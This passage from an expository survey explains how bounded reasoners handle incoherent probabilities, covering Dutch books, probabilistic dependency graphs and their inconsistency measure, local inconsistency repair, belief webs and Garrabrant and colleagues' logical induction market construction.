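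Ellis and Spiegler also show when limited propagation amounts to using a single, possibly mistaken, network. Such a network always exists if the true network has at most one path between any two variables, but may not exist if there are several. Whether or not such a network exists, the reasoner's beliefs about the unobserved variables at any one time form a joint distribution, but they can conflict with the reasoner's later beliefs.

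In the commuter example, the probability of missing the meeting is 0.5 if the train is late, 0.1 if it is on time, and 0.38 overall. Suppose a reasoner sees rain but can follow only one link from what it observes. It raises the probability of a late train to 0.9 but leaves the probability of a missed meeting at 0.38. When it learns whether the train is late, it will change the probability of a missed meeting to 0.5 or 0.1. By its own probabilities, it should expect that new value to average 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46.

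A bookmaker can exploit the difference. The bookmaker buys a ticket on the missed meeting from the reasoner for 38 cents and sells the reasoner, for 36 cents, a ticket that pays 40 cents if the train is late. If the train is late, the bookmaker pays out the 40 cents and sells the meeting ticket back for 50. If the train is on time, the bookmaker pays nothing and sells the meeting ticket back for 10. The reasoner loses 8 cents either way.

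## Can a reasoner record its contradictions and repair them gradually?

The reasoners in the previous section often contradicted themselves without knowing it. A reasoner could instead write down everything it believes, including the contradictions, measure how badly the beliefs conflict, and repair them when it has time. *Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (Richardson and Halpern, 2021) proposes a format for this. A *probabilistic dependency graph*, or PDG, is a graph of conditional probabilities that may be inconsistent with one another.

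### Guns and floomps

Their main example concerns Grok, who is visiting a neighbouring district. From her reading, she gives probability 0.95 to guns being illegal there. After talking to some locals, she gives probability 0.1 to "floomps" being illegal, though she doesn't know what the word means. A few hours later, a traumatic experience leaves her thinking that "floomp" is probably another word for gun. She now gives probability 0.92 to guns having the same legal status as floomps, whether floomps are legal or illegal.

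Her beliefs about floomps imply that guns are illegal with probability 0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.164, far below 0.95. Conversely, if guns are illegal with probability 0.95 and floomps with probability 0.1, then worlds where only guns are illegal have probability at least 0.85. The two therefore have the same status with probability at most 0.15, far below 0.92.

A Bayesian network always represents a coherent distribution, so Grok can't put all three beliefs into one. She has these options:

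| Network | Guns illegal | Floomps illegal | Same status |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrow, guns and floomps independent | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Arrow from floomps to guns | 0.164 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Arrow from guns to floomps | 0.95 | 0.878 | 0.92 |

Each network discards one of Grok's beliefs. If she draws an arrow, its direction determines whether she thinks floomps are probably legal, although she has no reason to prefer one direction. She also can't recover the number she discarded. Richardson and Halpern point out that the conflict might have come from confusing two definitions of "gun", in which case she would want her original numbers back. She might do better to notice the conflict and look up the law.

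In a PDG, each probability table belongs to an arrow. The table for an arrow from X to Y gives the probabilities of Y given X. An unconditional belief is an arrow from a dummy point that has only one possible value. Any number of arrows can point to the same variable. Grok's PDG has one arrow for each of her three beliefs. Adding the third doesn't change the meaning of the other two, and deleting it restores the PDG she had before. Each arrow also has a weight that expresses her confidence in its table.

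This makes it easy to combine information from different sources. Suppose Grok has a Bayesian network in which cancer depends on smoking and second-hand smoke, and she reads a study that found cancer in 10% of people who use tanning beds and 1% of those who don't. To add tanning beds to the network as a cause, she would need a probability of cancer for every combination of tanning and smoke exposure, which the study doesn't give. In a PDG, she can add an arrow with the study's figures. If her mother has always told her the figures are 15% and 2%, she can add a second arrow between the same two points and keep both sets.

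### Measuring the conflict

No joint distribution fits a contradictory PDG, but some come closer than others. Richardson and Halpern score a distribution μ by its *incompatibility* with the PDG:

Inc(μ) = sum over all arrows X → Y of β · (average over x of D(μ(Y given x) ‖ p(Y given x)))

In this formula, p is the arrow's table, β is its weight, and the average is over the values of X, using their probabilities under μ. D is relative entropy, the error in extra bits that the Chow–Liu method minimises. Here μ serves as the true distribution and p as the model. The PDG's *inconsistency* is the lowest score that any joint distribution achieves. If all the weights are positive, the inconsistency is zero exactly when the beliefs are coherent.

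We can work out Grok's score by hand if all three weights are 1. Her two beliefs about floomps together imply 0.164 for guns, so the task reduces to finding the best compromise between 0.164 and 0.95. The best compromise turns out to be the one whose odds are the geometric mean of the two. The odds for 0.95 are 19 to 1 and those for 0.164 are about 0.196 to 1, so the compromise has odds of about 1.93 to 1, or a probability of 0.66. The other probabilities follow from it:

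| Belief | Grok's probability | Best-fitting distribution | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns are illegal | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Floomps are illegal | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| They have the same status | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Her inconsistency is therefore about 1.48 bits. The best fit adjusts all three beliefs because a large change to one of them would give a higher total. Keeping both floomp beliefs intact and moving guns to 0.164 would give 2.98 bits.

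The weights also affect the score. If Grok had unlimited confidence in the 0.95, the best fit would raise floomps to 0.53, and the score would be 2.20 bits. Adding a belief, or increasing the confidence in one, can never lower the score.

The score also separates serious contradictions from trivial ones. The claim that any two of the three rival voters differ with probability 0.9 scores about 0.87 bits. The conflict between the study and Grok's mother over tanning beds scores less than 0.01 bits.

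Incompatibility alone does not always determine an answer. Before her traumatic experience, Grok had only her first two beliefs, and every distribution that matches them has zero incompatibility. Among those distributions, the probability that guns and floomps have the same status ranges from 0.05 to 0.15. PDGs therefore have a second score, which measures how far a distribution departs from the pattern of separate influences that the arrows suggest. Giving this score a tiny weight selects the distribution in which the two statuses are independent, and the answer is 0.14. If the PDG is a Bayesian network redrawn, the network's own distribution minimizes both scores.

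### Training as the removal of inconsistency

In machine learning, a *loss function* computes the number that training is meant to reduce. In *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph*, Richardson (2022) argues that many standard loss functions equal the inconsistency of a suitable PDG.

In the simplest case, a forecaster assigns probability 0.7 to a train being late and then sees that it is late. The PDG has one arrow for the forecast and one for the certain observation. Any distribution that fits the observation must assign probability 1 to the train being late, so the only mismatch is with the forecast. That mismatch is log₂(1/0.7), or about 0.51 bits. If the train had been on time, the mismatch would have been log₂(1/0.3), or about 1.74 bits. This mismatch is the *log loss*, the most common measure of error for models that output probabilities.

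If we replace the single observation with a data set and give the data unlimited confidence, the inconsistency becomes the average log loss minus a constant that depends only on the data. That average is the cross-entropy loss used to train most classifiers and language models. If two predictors of a number each have normally distributed noise, their inconsistency is proportional to the mean squared difference between them.

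Richardson concedes that the result about log loss is in some ways unsurprising, because the inconsistency score is built from relative entropies. More usefully, the result turns a choice of loss into a choice of beliefs and confidences, which people can argue about. For example, someone who uses cross-entropy has in effect decided to trust the data completely and the model only partly.

Ordinary training reduces the contradiction between a model's predictions and the data, but this does not by itself make the model coherent. Its answers to two differently worded questions can still conflict unless someone includes the relation between those answers in the PDG.

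### Does tolerating contradictions save computation?

Storing a contradiction takes almost no work. Grok's third belief needed one arrow and a table with two numbers, and it would have needed no more in a graph of a thousand variables. A reasoner that insisted on coherence would have had to resolve the conflict before accepting the new information.

Contradictions can be hard to find. Richardson, Halpern and De Sa (2023), in *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs*, proved that it is NP-hard to determine whether any distribution fits all of a PDG's tables. Measuring the inconsistency is #P-hard, even approximately, so a fast method for it could also be used to quickly count the solutions of any satisfiability problem.

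The coin network from the second section shows the connection. Its final statement is true when n fair coins solve a satisfiability problem. If we redraw the network as a PDG, give both scores full weight, and add the certain belief that the final statement is true, the lowest total score is the log loss for that statement. This equals n minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of solutions. For example, if the lowest total score for a network of 300 coins is 290 bits, the problem has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 solutions.

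Answering questions from a PDG is no easier than measuring its inconsistency. The natural answer to a question is the probability in the best-fitting distribution, so Grok would answer 0.66 if someone asked her how likely guns are to be illegal. She can find this answer by adding a trial belief that guns are illegal with probability h, then adjusting h until the total inconsistency is lowest. If h is 0.66, the total stays at 1.48 bits, and any other value raises it. Richardson and colleagues proved that an efficient version of this search needs few measurements, with only a few more for each extra digit of precision. They also proved the converse for graphs of bounded treewidth, where a reasoner that can answer questions quickly can also measure its inconsistency quickly.

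For such graphs they give the first polynomial-time algorithm for both problems. It turns the search for the best fit into an optimisation problem that commercial software can solve, and works with one small table for each bag of a tree decomposition. In tests on random PDGs of about ten variables, it was more accurate than general-purpose optimisers.

Even so, the guarantee is weaker than the one for an ordinary Bayesian network. At a fixed treewidth, doubling the size of a Bayesian network roughly doubles the work of exact inference, while doubling the size of a PDG multiplies the bound on that work by sixteen. With true-or-false variables, raising the treewidth by one has the same effects. Richardson and colleagues expect faster algorithms, but inference in PDGs can't become easier in general than inference in Bayesian networks, because Bayesian networks are a special case of PDGs.

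Tolerating contradictions therefore lets a reasoner postpone work, and sometimes avoid it. Grok may never need to know about floomps, or a lawyer may settle the question for her. But letting her beliefs conflict saves her computation only if she answers each question using some of them rather than all.

### Repairing one part at a time

Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues (2026), in *Local Inconsistency Resolution*, describe an algorithm, LIR for short, that does this. It repeats three steps:

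1. *Attention.* Choose which arrows to consider and how much weight to give each. The rest have weight zero.
2. *Control.* Choose which tables may change, and how freely.
3. *Update.* Find the distribution that best fits the arrows under attention, and change the controlled tables in whatever direction lowers the inconsistency fastest.

Suppose Grok attends to all three of her beliefs. If she controls only the one about guns, her 0.95 moves towards the best fit of 0.66. The best fit falls as her belief changes, and the two meet at 0.164, where the contradiction is gone. If she controls only her belief about floomps, she becomes more and more certain that they are illegal, but a conflict of about 0.005 bits remains even then, because the link between the two words can't imply more than 0.92 for guns. If she controls only the link, she gives up the idea that the words mean the same thing.

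Whoever chooses the control settings, not LIR itself, determines which of these repairs is right, and that choice is partly about evidence. Samiei and colleagues note that people are reluctant to revise direct observations or basic principles, so they adjust beliefs that are easier to change.

With suitable choices of attention and control, LIR reproduces many existing algorithms, including belief propagation. For an image classifier, an image and its correct label, the inconsistency of the three together is the usual training loss. LIR trains the classifier when it controls the classifier's parameters, and makes a prediction when it controls the label. When it controls the image, it produces an *adversarial example*, an image altered so that the classifier gives it a chosen label.

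#### What a narrow focus misses

Attending to fewer arrows can lower the measured inconsistency but never raise it, so a local check tends to make the reasoner look more coherent than it is. In the extreme case of the three voters, any two of the claims are compatible, so their measured inconsistency is zero. A reasoner that attends to two claims at a time will therefore never find anything to repair, however often it switches pairs.

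Samiei and colleagues also acknowledge that fixing one inconsistency "can easily create others out of view". Suppose Grok expects the local hunting shop to be shut with probability 0.9 if guns are illegal and 0.1 if they are legal, and separately gives probability 0.86 to its being shut. These beliefs fit her original probability of 0.95 that guns are illegal, since 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. If she then removes a contradiction by lowering that 0.95 to 0.164 while thinking only about floomps, her beliefs about guns imply a probability of 0.23 that the shop is shut, which contradicts her 0.86. She may find this new contradiction later through LIR, when she considers the shop, but Samiei and colleagues leave open the conditions under which the whole process settles down.

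#### The experiments

To test LIR, they generated four small PDGs with random, conflicting tables and ran 20 rounds of repair with three ways of directing attention:

| Arrows under attention | Inconsistency removed | Change in the best-fitting distribution |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 99.2% | 0.39 |
| A random half | 72.2% | 0.26 |
| All those touching one random variable | 99.4% | 0.32 |

The last column gives the largest change in the probability of any event, averaged over the four graphs. This matters because a reasoner can remove every contradiction by making all its probabilities uniform, but it would lose its knowledge. A change of 0.39 is large, so the repaired beliefs were often quite different from the best compromise between the original ones.

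Attending to one variable and its neighbours worked as well as attending to everything, while attending to a random half did much worse. This suggests that a local focus should follow the structure of the graph. But the graphs had only four to seven variables with two or three values each, so even the largest had at most 2,187 worlds, which a computer could easily list. One variable and its neighbours may also make up much of a graph that small. The experiment doesn't show how well local repair works on graphs too large to repair globally, which is where a bounded reasoner would need it.

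A larger experiment tested a loss function suggested by the theory. *GFlowNets* are neural networks that build objects step by step and learn to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. A standard loss for them, called trajectory balance, compares the network's model of how to build an object with a model of how to take it apart. Samiei and colleagues derived this loss from LIR and got the same formula divided by the number of steps, which stops long constructions from dominating the training. They made the same change to a related loss, log-partition variance.

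They compared the versions on four artificial tasks, each with 331,776 possible objects. The error was the total difference between the learned and correct probabilities, which can range from 0 to 2. On the task whose rewards followed an exclusive-or rule, the change lowered the median error from 1.74 to 1.23 for trajectory balance and from 1.49 to 1.24 for the other loss. On the other three tasks, the error differed by at most 0.004.

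The evidence on speed is mixed, although the paper's summary says that the new loss improves convergence. By one measure, the share of training needed to bring the loss within twice its final value, the modified trajectory balance was slower than the original on all four tasks, while the modified version of the other loss was faster on three. The theory led to a change that helped on one difficult task, but the change concerned how to weight training examples, so it is weak support for LIR as an account of how to repair beliefs.

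### Agents as webs of beliefs

In 2026 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed that any intelligent agent is normally only locally consistent. On this view, an agent is a *belief web*, in which each belief is usually consistent with those near it but not necessarily with the rest. Consistency across the whole web is at most an ideal that a perfectly rational agent would reach. If Ngo is right, theories that describe an agent by a single probability distribution leave out something basic.

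PDGs come close to what he has in mind, and so does logical induction, in which traders on an internal market set the probabilities. But he thinks both have too little structure, because each has only one layer of beliefs and one layer of constraints on them. People build concepts from simpler ones, in many layers, whereas an arrow in a PDG can't connect other arrows. One critic replied that a fixed number of layers is sometimes enough, and that traders can already reason about statements about their own market.

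Ngo also wants to explain actions and goals as beliefs. An action is a belief that makes itself true, as when someone's expectation of raising an arm causes the arm to rise. Suppose a runner has a 0.36 chance of winning a race if they train and a 0.04 chance if they don't, and expects to train with probability 0.25. The runner's overall chance of winning is 0.12. If we represent the goal of winning by setting that number to 0.28, the runner can restore consistency by raising the probability of training to 0.75.

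Ngo sees two problems with this. A runner who wants to win should simply train, and the figure of 0.75 depends on the arbitrary target. If the target is above 0.36, no probability of training makes the beliefs consistent, so the runner has to distort some other belief. Ngo proposes replacing the target with a gentle upward pull on the probability of winning. Evidence holds the two conditional probabilities in place, but nothing holds the probability of training, so it rises towards 1. A fully rational agent would be the limiting case where the pull is vanishingly weak compared with the evidence.

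Samiei and colleagues have a related model, which Ngo suspects has the same problems. They represent preferences as an optimistic belief, which conflicts more with worse outcomes. If the reasoner has unlimited confidence in its beliefs about the state of the world, the least inconsistent action is the one with the highest expected utility, so the runner would train. That avoids both of Ngo's problems, but the reasoner has to compare all its actions, which he hoped would be unnecessary. If the optimistic belief has unlimited weight instead, the reasoner picks the action with the best possible outcome, however improbable that outcome is.

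Ngo leaves several questions open. A web that changes gradually may get stuck in a consistent but poor arrangement, such as one in which the runner doesn't train because the runner doesn't expect to. He suggests that exploring hypothetical situations might help it escape, but he hasn't worked out a method. He also has no precise account of beliefs about the web itself, or of what makes a belief true when its concepts are vague.

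#### Are beliefs true or false?

That last question underlies a separate objection Ngo has raised to Bayesian theories of knowledge. These theories assume that every statement is either true or false, but he argues that many useful statements are neither. For example, "The Earth is a sphere" is roughly true, and it is exactly true that all points on a sphere's surface are equally far from its centre. Together they imply that all points on the Earth's surface are equally far from its centre, which would mean that there are no mountains.

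He concludes that we should judge whole models of the world by how close they are to the truth. Bayesian reasoning would be a special case, suitable when someone has already constructed all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is true. He argues that most scientific work goes into constructing the hypotheses. A *bit* of evidence rules out half the possibilities, so if every physicist with a doctorate had contributed even one bit about how to unify gravity with quantum theory, they would have solved the problem many times over.

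Critics replied that degrees of truth don't solve this problem. If someone says a shop is 500 metres away and it is 510, the error is 10 metres, which is more informative than any degree of truth. If the only water in a refrigerator is in the cells of an eggplant, "There is water in the refrigerator" is true in one sense and false in another. A Bayesian can treat the speaker's meaning as another unknown, which may remain even when all the physical facts are known. Ngo answered that there is sometimes no meaning to discover. Someone who predicts that humanity will be extinct in a century may never have considered whether people who had uploaded their minds to computers would count.

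Another participant defended degrees of truth for a different reason. "This sentence is false" can't consistently be true or false, but it can have a truth value of one half.

This dispute is largely independent of whether an agent's beliefs are consistent. The tables in a PDG can conflict, but every variable still has a definite value in each world, so PDGs let Ngo represent contradictory beliefs but not vague ones.

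## Can beliefs be incoherent today and still be hard to exploit?

A reasoner that repairs its beliefs gradually will have some contradictions among them at any given time. By de Finetti's standard it is then open to a Dutch book, even if no bookmaker could find the right bets in any practical amount of time. A weaker standard would count only the contradictions that someone with limited computing time could find and profit from.

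### Coherence with what the reasoner knows so far

The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed one such standard in 1967. Under his rule, a reasoner has to be certain only of what it knows, and has to add the probabilities of two statements only if it knows that they can't both be true. It may know the premises of an argument but not know the conclusion until it draws the inference. So a reasoner can be unsure about the two secret primes in the earlier example without breaking the rule. But like other relaxed rules, Hacking's lets the reasoner assign any probability to a statement until there is a proof.

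Haim Gaifman suggested in 2004 that a reasoner should work with a limited collection of sentences, and its probabilities should respect only the logical relations it can derive within that collection. Someone who wonders whether a large number is prime might include some sentences about small divisors and ignore the rest of arithmetic. Adding a sentence to the collection can reveal a logical relation that makes the old probabilities incoherent, and coherence alone doesn't determine which of them to change.

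Paolo Baldi and Hykel Hosni limit the depth of the reasoning instead. Some inferences use only information the reasoner already has. If it knows that there is rain or a strike, and that there is no rain, it can conclude that there is a strike. But if it knows that there is rain or a strike, and that either would delay the train, it has to suppose first that it is raining and then that it isn't to conclude that the train is delayed. The depth of an argument is the number of such suppositions nested inside each other. A reasoner limited to depth 0 needn't even be certain that it will either rain or not rain. At any fixed depth, and under some further restrictions, the reasoning takes polynomial time, and as the depth increases it approaches ordinary probability. But the exponent of the polynomial also rises with the depth, and any logical connection that takes more depth than the limit allows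 has no effect on the reasoner's beliefs.

None of these rules covers links that the reasoner suspects but can't yet prove. A 2012 algorithm by the AI researcher Abram Demski has the same gap. It revises its probabilities in stages and approaches a coherent distribution, but it can give a theorem an arbitrary probability until it finds a proof.

In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues tried to close the gap by requiring the reasoner to notice patterns. They consider programs that list sentences one after another and produce the nth sentence in time polynomial in n. A reasoner is *inductively coherent* if it meets three conditions:

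- Its probability for a plain contradiction tends to 0.
- If each sentence on such a list provably implies the next, the probability it gives the nth sentence at stage n converges.
- If the axioms prove, for every n, that exactly one of the nth entries on three such lists is true, the probabilities it gives those entries at stage n tend to a total of 1.

Most of what the conditions guarantee comes from the third. For example, if the second and third lists just repeat a contradiction, the first list contains only theorems, and their probabilities must tend to 1, however long their proofs are. A list may also repeat a single sentence forever, so the conditions make the reasoner's beliefs about each fixed sentence coherent in the limit.

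Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets all three conditions, but they acknowledge that the conditions allow strange beliefs about unpredictable facts. For example, if a digit of π is too far out to compute, the reasoner's probabilities for its ten possible values should add up to about 1, but they could be 0.91 for a 7 and 0.01 for each of the others.

### Prices, traders and exploitation

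Logical induction rules out such beliefs by treating probabilities as prices in a market. The definition that Garrabrant and colleagues give has several parts.

A *deductive process* is a program that publishes a growing list of proved sentences. On day n, for example, it might publish every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Each day the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence. As in de Finetti's set-up, it will buy or sell tickets at that price, each paying 1 euro if the sentence is true.

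A *trader* is a program that places an order each day. It is efficiently computable if it can write its order for day n in time polynomial in n. The order can depend on past prices and on that day's prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

A world is *plausible* on day n if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence proved so far true. It may still be impossible for reasons nobody has discovered. In each plausible world, a trader's *plausible worth* is its cash plus the value of its tickets in that world. A trader *exploits* the reasoner if its plausible worths, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

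Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50, and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader's worst plausible worth before then is −4.50 euros, on day 9. From day 10, each ticket is worth 1 euro in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever and therefore exploits the reasoner.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader that buys ten tickets on A at 0.20 euros each and ten on B at 0.30 pays 5 euros. Once the deductive process publishes "A or B", the tickets together are worth at least 10 euros in every plausible world.

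This standard is much weaker than de Finetti's. The person who chose the two secret primes can still buy a ticket from a logical inductor for 25 cents and be certain of receiving 1 euro. But a single fact yields only a limited profit if the ticket's price moves to 1 euro once the fact is proved, so a trader can exploit the reasoner only through a mistake that the reasoner keeps making.

### How a trader profits from P(A) + P(not A) ≠ 1

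Suppose that each day the reasoner assigns probability 0.6 to a new claim A and 0.3 to its negation. A trader could buy a ticket on each for a total of 90 cents, where a ticket pays $1 if its claim is true. In every plausible world, exactly one of the two claims is true, so the trader gains 10 cents without knowing anything about A.

Because orders must be continuous, we can let the trader buy a quantity equal to the gap. When the two prices add up to 0.9, it buys a tenth of a ticket on each. It pays 9 cents for something worth 10 cents, so it gains 1 cent a day. If the total is above 1, it sells instead. If the gap lasts forever, the trader's gain has no upper limit and its worth never falls below zero, so these prices can't belong to a logical inductor. If the reasoner corrects itself after a hundred days, the trader's profit stops at 1 euro, so it doesn't exploit the reasoner.

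Other traders look for other patterns. Checking two beliefs at a time couldn't reveal the contradiction about the three rival voters, but a trader that looks at all three can profit from it.

Some patterns take longer to exploit. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, although there is no general proof that it does. If the reasoner's prices for the three possible outputs add up to 0.9, a trader can buy all three tickets, but its profit is certain only once the deductive process has settled the output for that input. The trader has to limit how many unsettled tickets it holds, or its plausible worth could fall without limit. It can do this and still exploit any reasoner that keeps making the mistake. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a general version of this result for every linear relation between truth values that an efficient program can list.

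### The algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists by constructing one. Their algorithm simulates the traders and chooses prices at which they can collectively gain almost nothing.

The algorithm starts by listing every efficiently computable trader. No general method can determine whether a program always finishes in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists every combination of a program and a polynomial time limit. A program that exceeds its time limit places no order that day.

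The algorithm then gives each trader a budget of b euros and shrinks any order that could bring the trader's plausible worth below −b euros. It has no way to determine how much a successful strategy needs to risk, so it runs a copy of each trader for every whole-number budget.

A *trading firm* combines all these copies. The kth trader joins on day k, and the firm multiplies the orders of that trader's copy with budget b by 2^−(k+b). With these weights, the firm would lose only 2 euros if every copy lost its entire budget. If any trader could exploit the prices, one of its copies could too. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited profit and lose at most 2 euros on all the others, so it would exploit the prices as well. The reasoner therefore only has to set prices that the firm can't exploit.

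To see how prices are set, suppose the firm has only two traders and there is only one sentence. At price p, the first trader orders 0.9 − p tickets and the second orders 0.1 − p, where a negative order is a sale. If the first trader has three times the weight of the second, the firm's order is 3(0.9 − p) + (0.1 − p) = 2.8 − 4p. The order is zero at a price of 0.7, where the first trader's purchases cancel the second's sales. At that price the firm gains nothing whether the sentence is true or false.

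With many sentences, the order for one can depend on the prices of others, so the algorithm has to balance them all at once. The proof that this is possible uses a rule that raises each sentence's price by the number of tickets the firm would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, stopping at 0 or 1. The new prices depend continuously on the old ones, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm either doesn't trade a sentence, buys it for 1 euro, or sells it for nothing, so it can't profit in any world.

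The exact prices may be irrational numbers, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one that limits the firm's gain on day n to 2^−n euros in every world. Over all days, these gains add up to at most 1 euro, so the firm can't exploit the prices, and therefore no trader can.

Continuity also deals with the paradoxical statement S that a restricted reasoner had to leave off its list. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 0.5. A trader that could buy whenever the price was below 0.5 and sell otherwise would profit at every price. A continuous trader has to buy less and less as the price approaches 0.5 from below, and at some price it makes no trade. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the reasoner considers a new sentence of this kind each day, the sentences' prices tend to 0.5. The prices get so close to 0.5 that efficient traders can't tell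 which side they are on.

### What a logical inductor learns

*Convergence* means the price of each sentence eventually settles. If a price kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy a ticket at the lower price, sell it at the higher one, and earn 20 cents on every swing.

*Limit coherence* means that the final prices all come from one joint distribution over the worlds that fit the axioms. A theorem's price must therefore approach 1. If it settled at 0.95, a trader could wait for the proof and then gain 5 cents a day. Sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute end up strictly between 0 and 1. Such a price can't fall to 0, because a trader could spend 50 cents when it drops below 1/2, another 25 cents when it drops below 1/4, and so on. The trader would spend at most 1 euro in total but get at least one ticket each time. Some plausible world always makes those tickets pay,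 so if the price fell towards 0, the trader's plausible worth would grow without limit.

Like Demski's earlier algorithm, a logical inductor is coherent in the limit. It also learns many patterns long before the proofs arrive, a property called *provability induction*. If an efficient program lists one theorem after another, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1. For the program that outputs 0, 1 or 2, the inductor learns to assign high probability by day n to the claim that input n gives one of these outputs, even if running the program would take vastly longer. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

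#### Remote digits of π

The claim "the nth digit of π is a 7" is too easy to be a good example. A trader can compute the nth digit in time polynomial in n, so the inductor eventually has to price the claim close to 0 or 1 on day n. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore choose the digit positions using the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. In its usual version, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is far too large to write out. A program can still write down each claim quickly, because it needs only the function's definition.

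Suppose one in ten of these digits is a 7, and no efficient rule, even one that uses the inductor's own prices, can pick out a group in which sevens are more or less common. Then the price of the nth claim on day n tends to 0.10. If the prices stayed at 0.05, a trader could keep buying tickets and gain 5 cents on each, on average. The same applies to the other nine digits, so a logical inductor can't keep pricing a 7 at 0.91 and each alternative at 0.01. Nobody has proved that the digits of π are this unpredictable, but no known pattern suggests otherwise.

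The 0.10 is only a temporary estimate. If the deductive process eventually settles the digit, the price moves to 0 or 1.

#### Calibration

A logical inductor is also calibrated in a limited sense. Suppose the price of the day's claim is between 0.75 and 0.85 on infinitely many days, and the deductive process eventually settles every claim. If the proportion of those days' claims that are true converges, its limit is in that range.

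Sometimes the proportion of true claims doesn't converge. For example, claims might come in batches of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where every claim in a batch says that the same unpredictable digit of π is even, and each batch uses a different digit. A reasoner should give each claim a probability of 0.5. But after a large batch, at least 90% of all the claims so far share that batch's truth value, so the reasoner looks badly calibrated although it made no avoidable mistake. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the average error tends to zero if we count only claims spaced far enough apart for an efficient program to learn each answer before the next prediction.

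#### Self-trust

A logical inductor can have beliefs about its own prices, and these beliefs also become accurate. Its price for a claim today approaches the average price it expects to give the claim later. The reasoner that saw rain but left its probability of a missed meeting unchanged failed this test. A logical inductor may make that mistake for a while, but not indefinitely.

If we ask an inductor how probable a claim is on the assumption that it will later price the claim above 0.95, its answer tends to be at least 0.95, even if it currently considers the claim improbable. This property is called *self-trust*. A sensible exception is a sentence that is true exactly when its price on a certain future day is below 0.5. If we assume that price will be exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, and the inductor learns to give it a probability near 0 on that assumption. The theorem avoids this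 case by using assumptions with slightly blurred boundaries, such as "the price will be roughly 0.5 or more".

#### Programs that never stop, and evidence about the world

The earlier proof of uncomputability still applies to logical inductors. If a program never stops but the axioms can't prove it, an inductor's probability that it runs forever can't converge to 1. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability on day n that the program stops within f(n) steps tends to 0 as n grows.

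A logical inductor can also learn from observation. Suppose the language has a symbol for whether it rains each day, and none of the axioms concern the weather. In the limit, the inductor gives any finite weather record at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Ray Solomonoff's universal predictor gives it. That predictor is uncomputable and combines every computable hypothesis, giving simpler ones more weight.

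### What remains without a guarantee

The logical induction criterion doesn't require beliefs to be coherent on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor would still be one if we set all its prices to 0 on day 23. Conditional probabilities can also be incoherent early on. If the inductor hasn't yet learned how "and" works for sentences A and B, it might give B a probability of 0.01 and "A and B" a probability of 0.12. Dividing the second by the first gives A a probability of 1,200% given B, so the definition of conditional probability caps the result at 100%.

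There is also no general method for calculating the day by which a theorem's price will come close to 1 and stay there, for much the same reason that no program can calculate in general when its probabilities are nearly final.

Garrabrant and colleagues give no formula for the algorithm's running time. They say it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions, and they expect some trade-off between the time spent each day and the number of days needed to converge. They call the running time abysmal and say that logical inductors aren't meant for practical use. The algorithm is slow because it tests each list of prices by going through every combination of truth values for the sentences the firm trades, and the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable.

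No algorithm could make a logical inductor as fast as its traders. If the inductor could compute its prices for day n in time polynomial in n, a trader could run the same computation before placing its order. From the price of the day's paradoxical sentence, the trader could work out whether the sentence was true and gain at least 50 cents each time. The word "efficient" in the definition therefore applies to the bookmakers that a logical inductor resists, not to the inductor itself.

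A logical inductor also spends that time indiscriminately. Someone who has to decide by tomorrow whether a bridge is safe can't direct it to concentrate on the bridge.

### Is this the right standard?

The criterion measures exploitation only over unlimited time. A reasoner could have absurd beliefs for 10^100 days, then switch to the algorithm above, and still satisfy the criterion. The criterion alone therefore gives us no reason to trust a logical inductor's beliefs on any day within our lifetimes.

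The algorithm itself does somewhat better. The firm can never gain more than 1 euro, and all but one of its traders can together lose at most 2 euros, so the copy of the kth trader with a budget of b euros can never win more than 3 × 2^(k+b) euros. For the first trader with a budget of 1 euro, the limit is 12 euros. For the hundredth trader with the same budget, it is about 7.6 × 10^30 euros, so a trader gaining 1 cent a day could continue for more than 10^32 days. The limit applies from the first day, but it is low enough to matter only for the first few traders on the list.

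Another objection is that the criterion demands too much. A sensible person might learn that the binary digits of π look random, give each one a probability of 1/2, and stop there. A logical inductor eventually has to get the nth digit right by day n, and do the same for the square root of 2 and every other number whose digits an efficient program can compute. One can reply that a reasoner with enough time to calculate a digit should know it. But a person would choose which digits were worth calculating, while the inductor has to keep up with every efficient program at once.

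This makes the algorithm hard to approximate. It can't ignore traders with tiny weights, because a tiny fraction of an unlimited profit is still unlimited. It could defend against a smaller class of traders, such as those that run in time proportional to n² or have short programs. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter time limit on traders gives a less capable inductor that runs faster. They also compare their theory to Solomonoff's. Nobody can run his predictor, but many practical methods in statistics and machine learning share its approach of consulting many predictors, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity. The comparison is a reason to study logical induction, but it doesn't tell us how to make a fast version.

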